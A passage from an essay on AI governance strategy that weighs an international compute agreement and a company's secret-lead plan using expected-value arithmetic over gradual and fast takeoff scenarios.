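Plan A would reduce racing, secrecy and the temptation to act alone. But the agreement could still collapse with large stocks of chips ready for use, and the plan gives two governments great power over everyone else's computers. To deal with a collapse, the plan relies on a mutual threat to destroy those chips, which carries the risks of sabotage and escalation discussed earlier.

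It is also expensive if takeoff would have been gradual anyway, and Mowshowitz says plainly that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. The break-even formula shows what supporters need to believe. Suppose the plan costs 6 in a gradual takeoff, three times as much as before, and still gains 10 in a fast one. If it doesn't change the chance of a fast takeoff, it loses 1.2. If it lowers that chance from 30% to 10%, it gains

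$$0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 6 + 0.2 \times (40 - 10 - 6) = 3.6.$$

Plan A breaks even if it lowers the chance by 5 points, so the case for it depends on the agreement actually slowing AI. A secret sprint, however, becomes less valuable the more it speeds up AI improvement.

### Revising a plan

A company might plan to build a secret lead and use it for safety work. If this is the plan from the first calculation, and it raises the chance of a fast takeoff by 10 points, the plan loses 1.2.

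The company can keep its protection of model weights, which is useful at any speed. It can stop hiding what its models can do, and give outside evaluators the scores of internal models within days. It can give up the sprint and prepare a slowdown with its competitors, to begin when an outside body finds that AI is doing an agreed share of research. The company would lose some of its advantage in a fast takeoff. Say the plan's gain there falls from 10 to 7, while its cost in a gradual takeoff falls from 2 to 0.5 and the rise in the chance of a fast takeoff falls from 10 points to 1. Its value is now

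$$0.3 \times 7 - 0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.01 \times (40 - 7 - 0.5) \approx 1.4.$$

A defender of the original plan could object that the revision gives up 3 units in the case that matters most. But on these figures, the original is better only if it raises the chance of a fast takeoff by less than about 0.6 percentage points. If it does add 10 points, it is better only if that chance was already above 88%.
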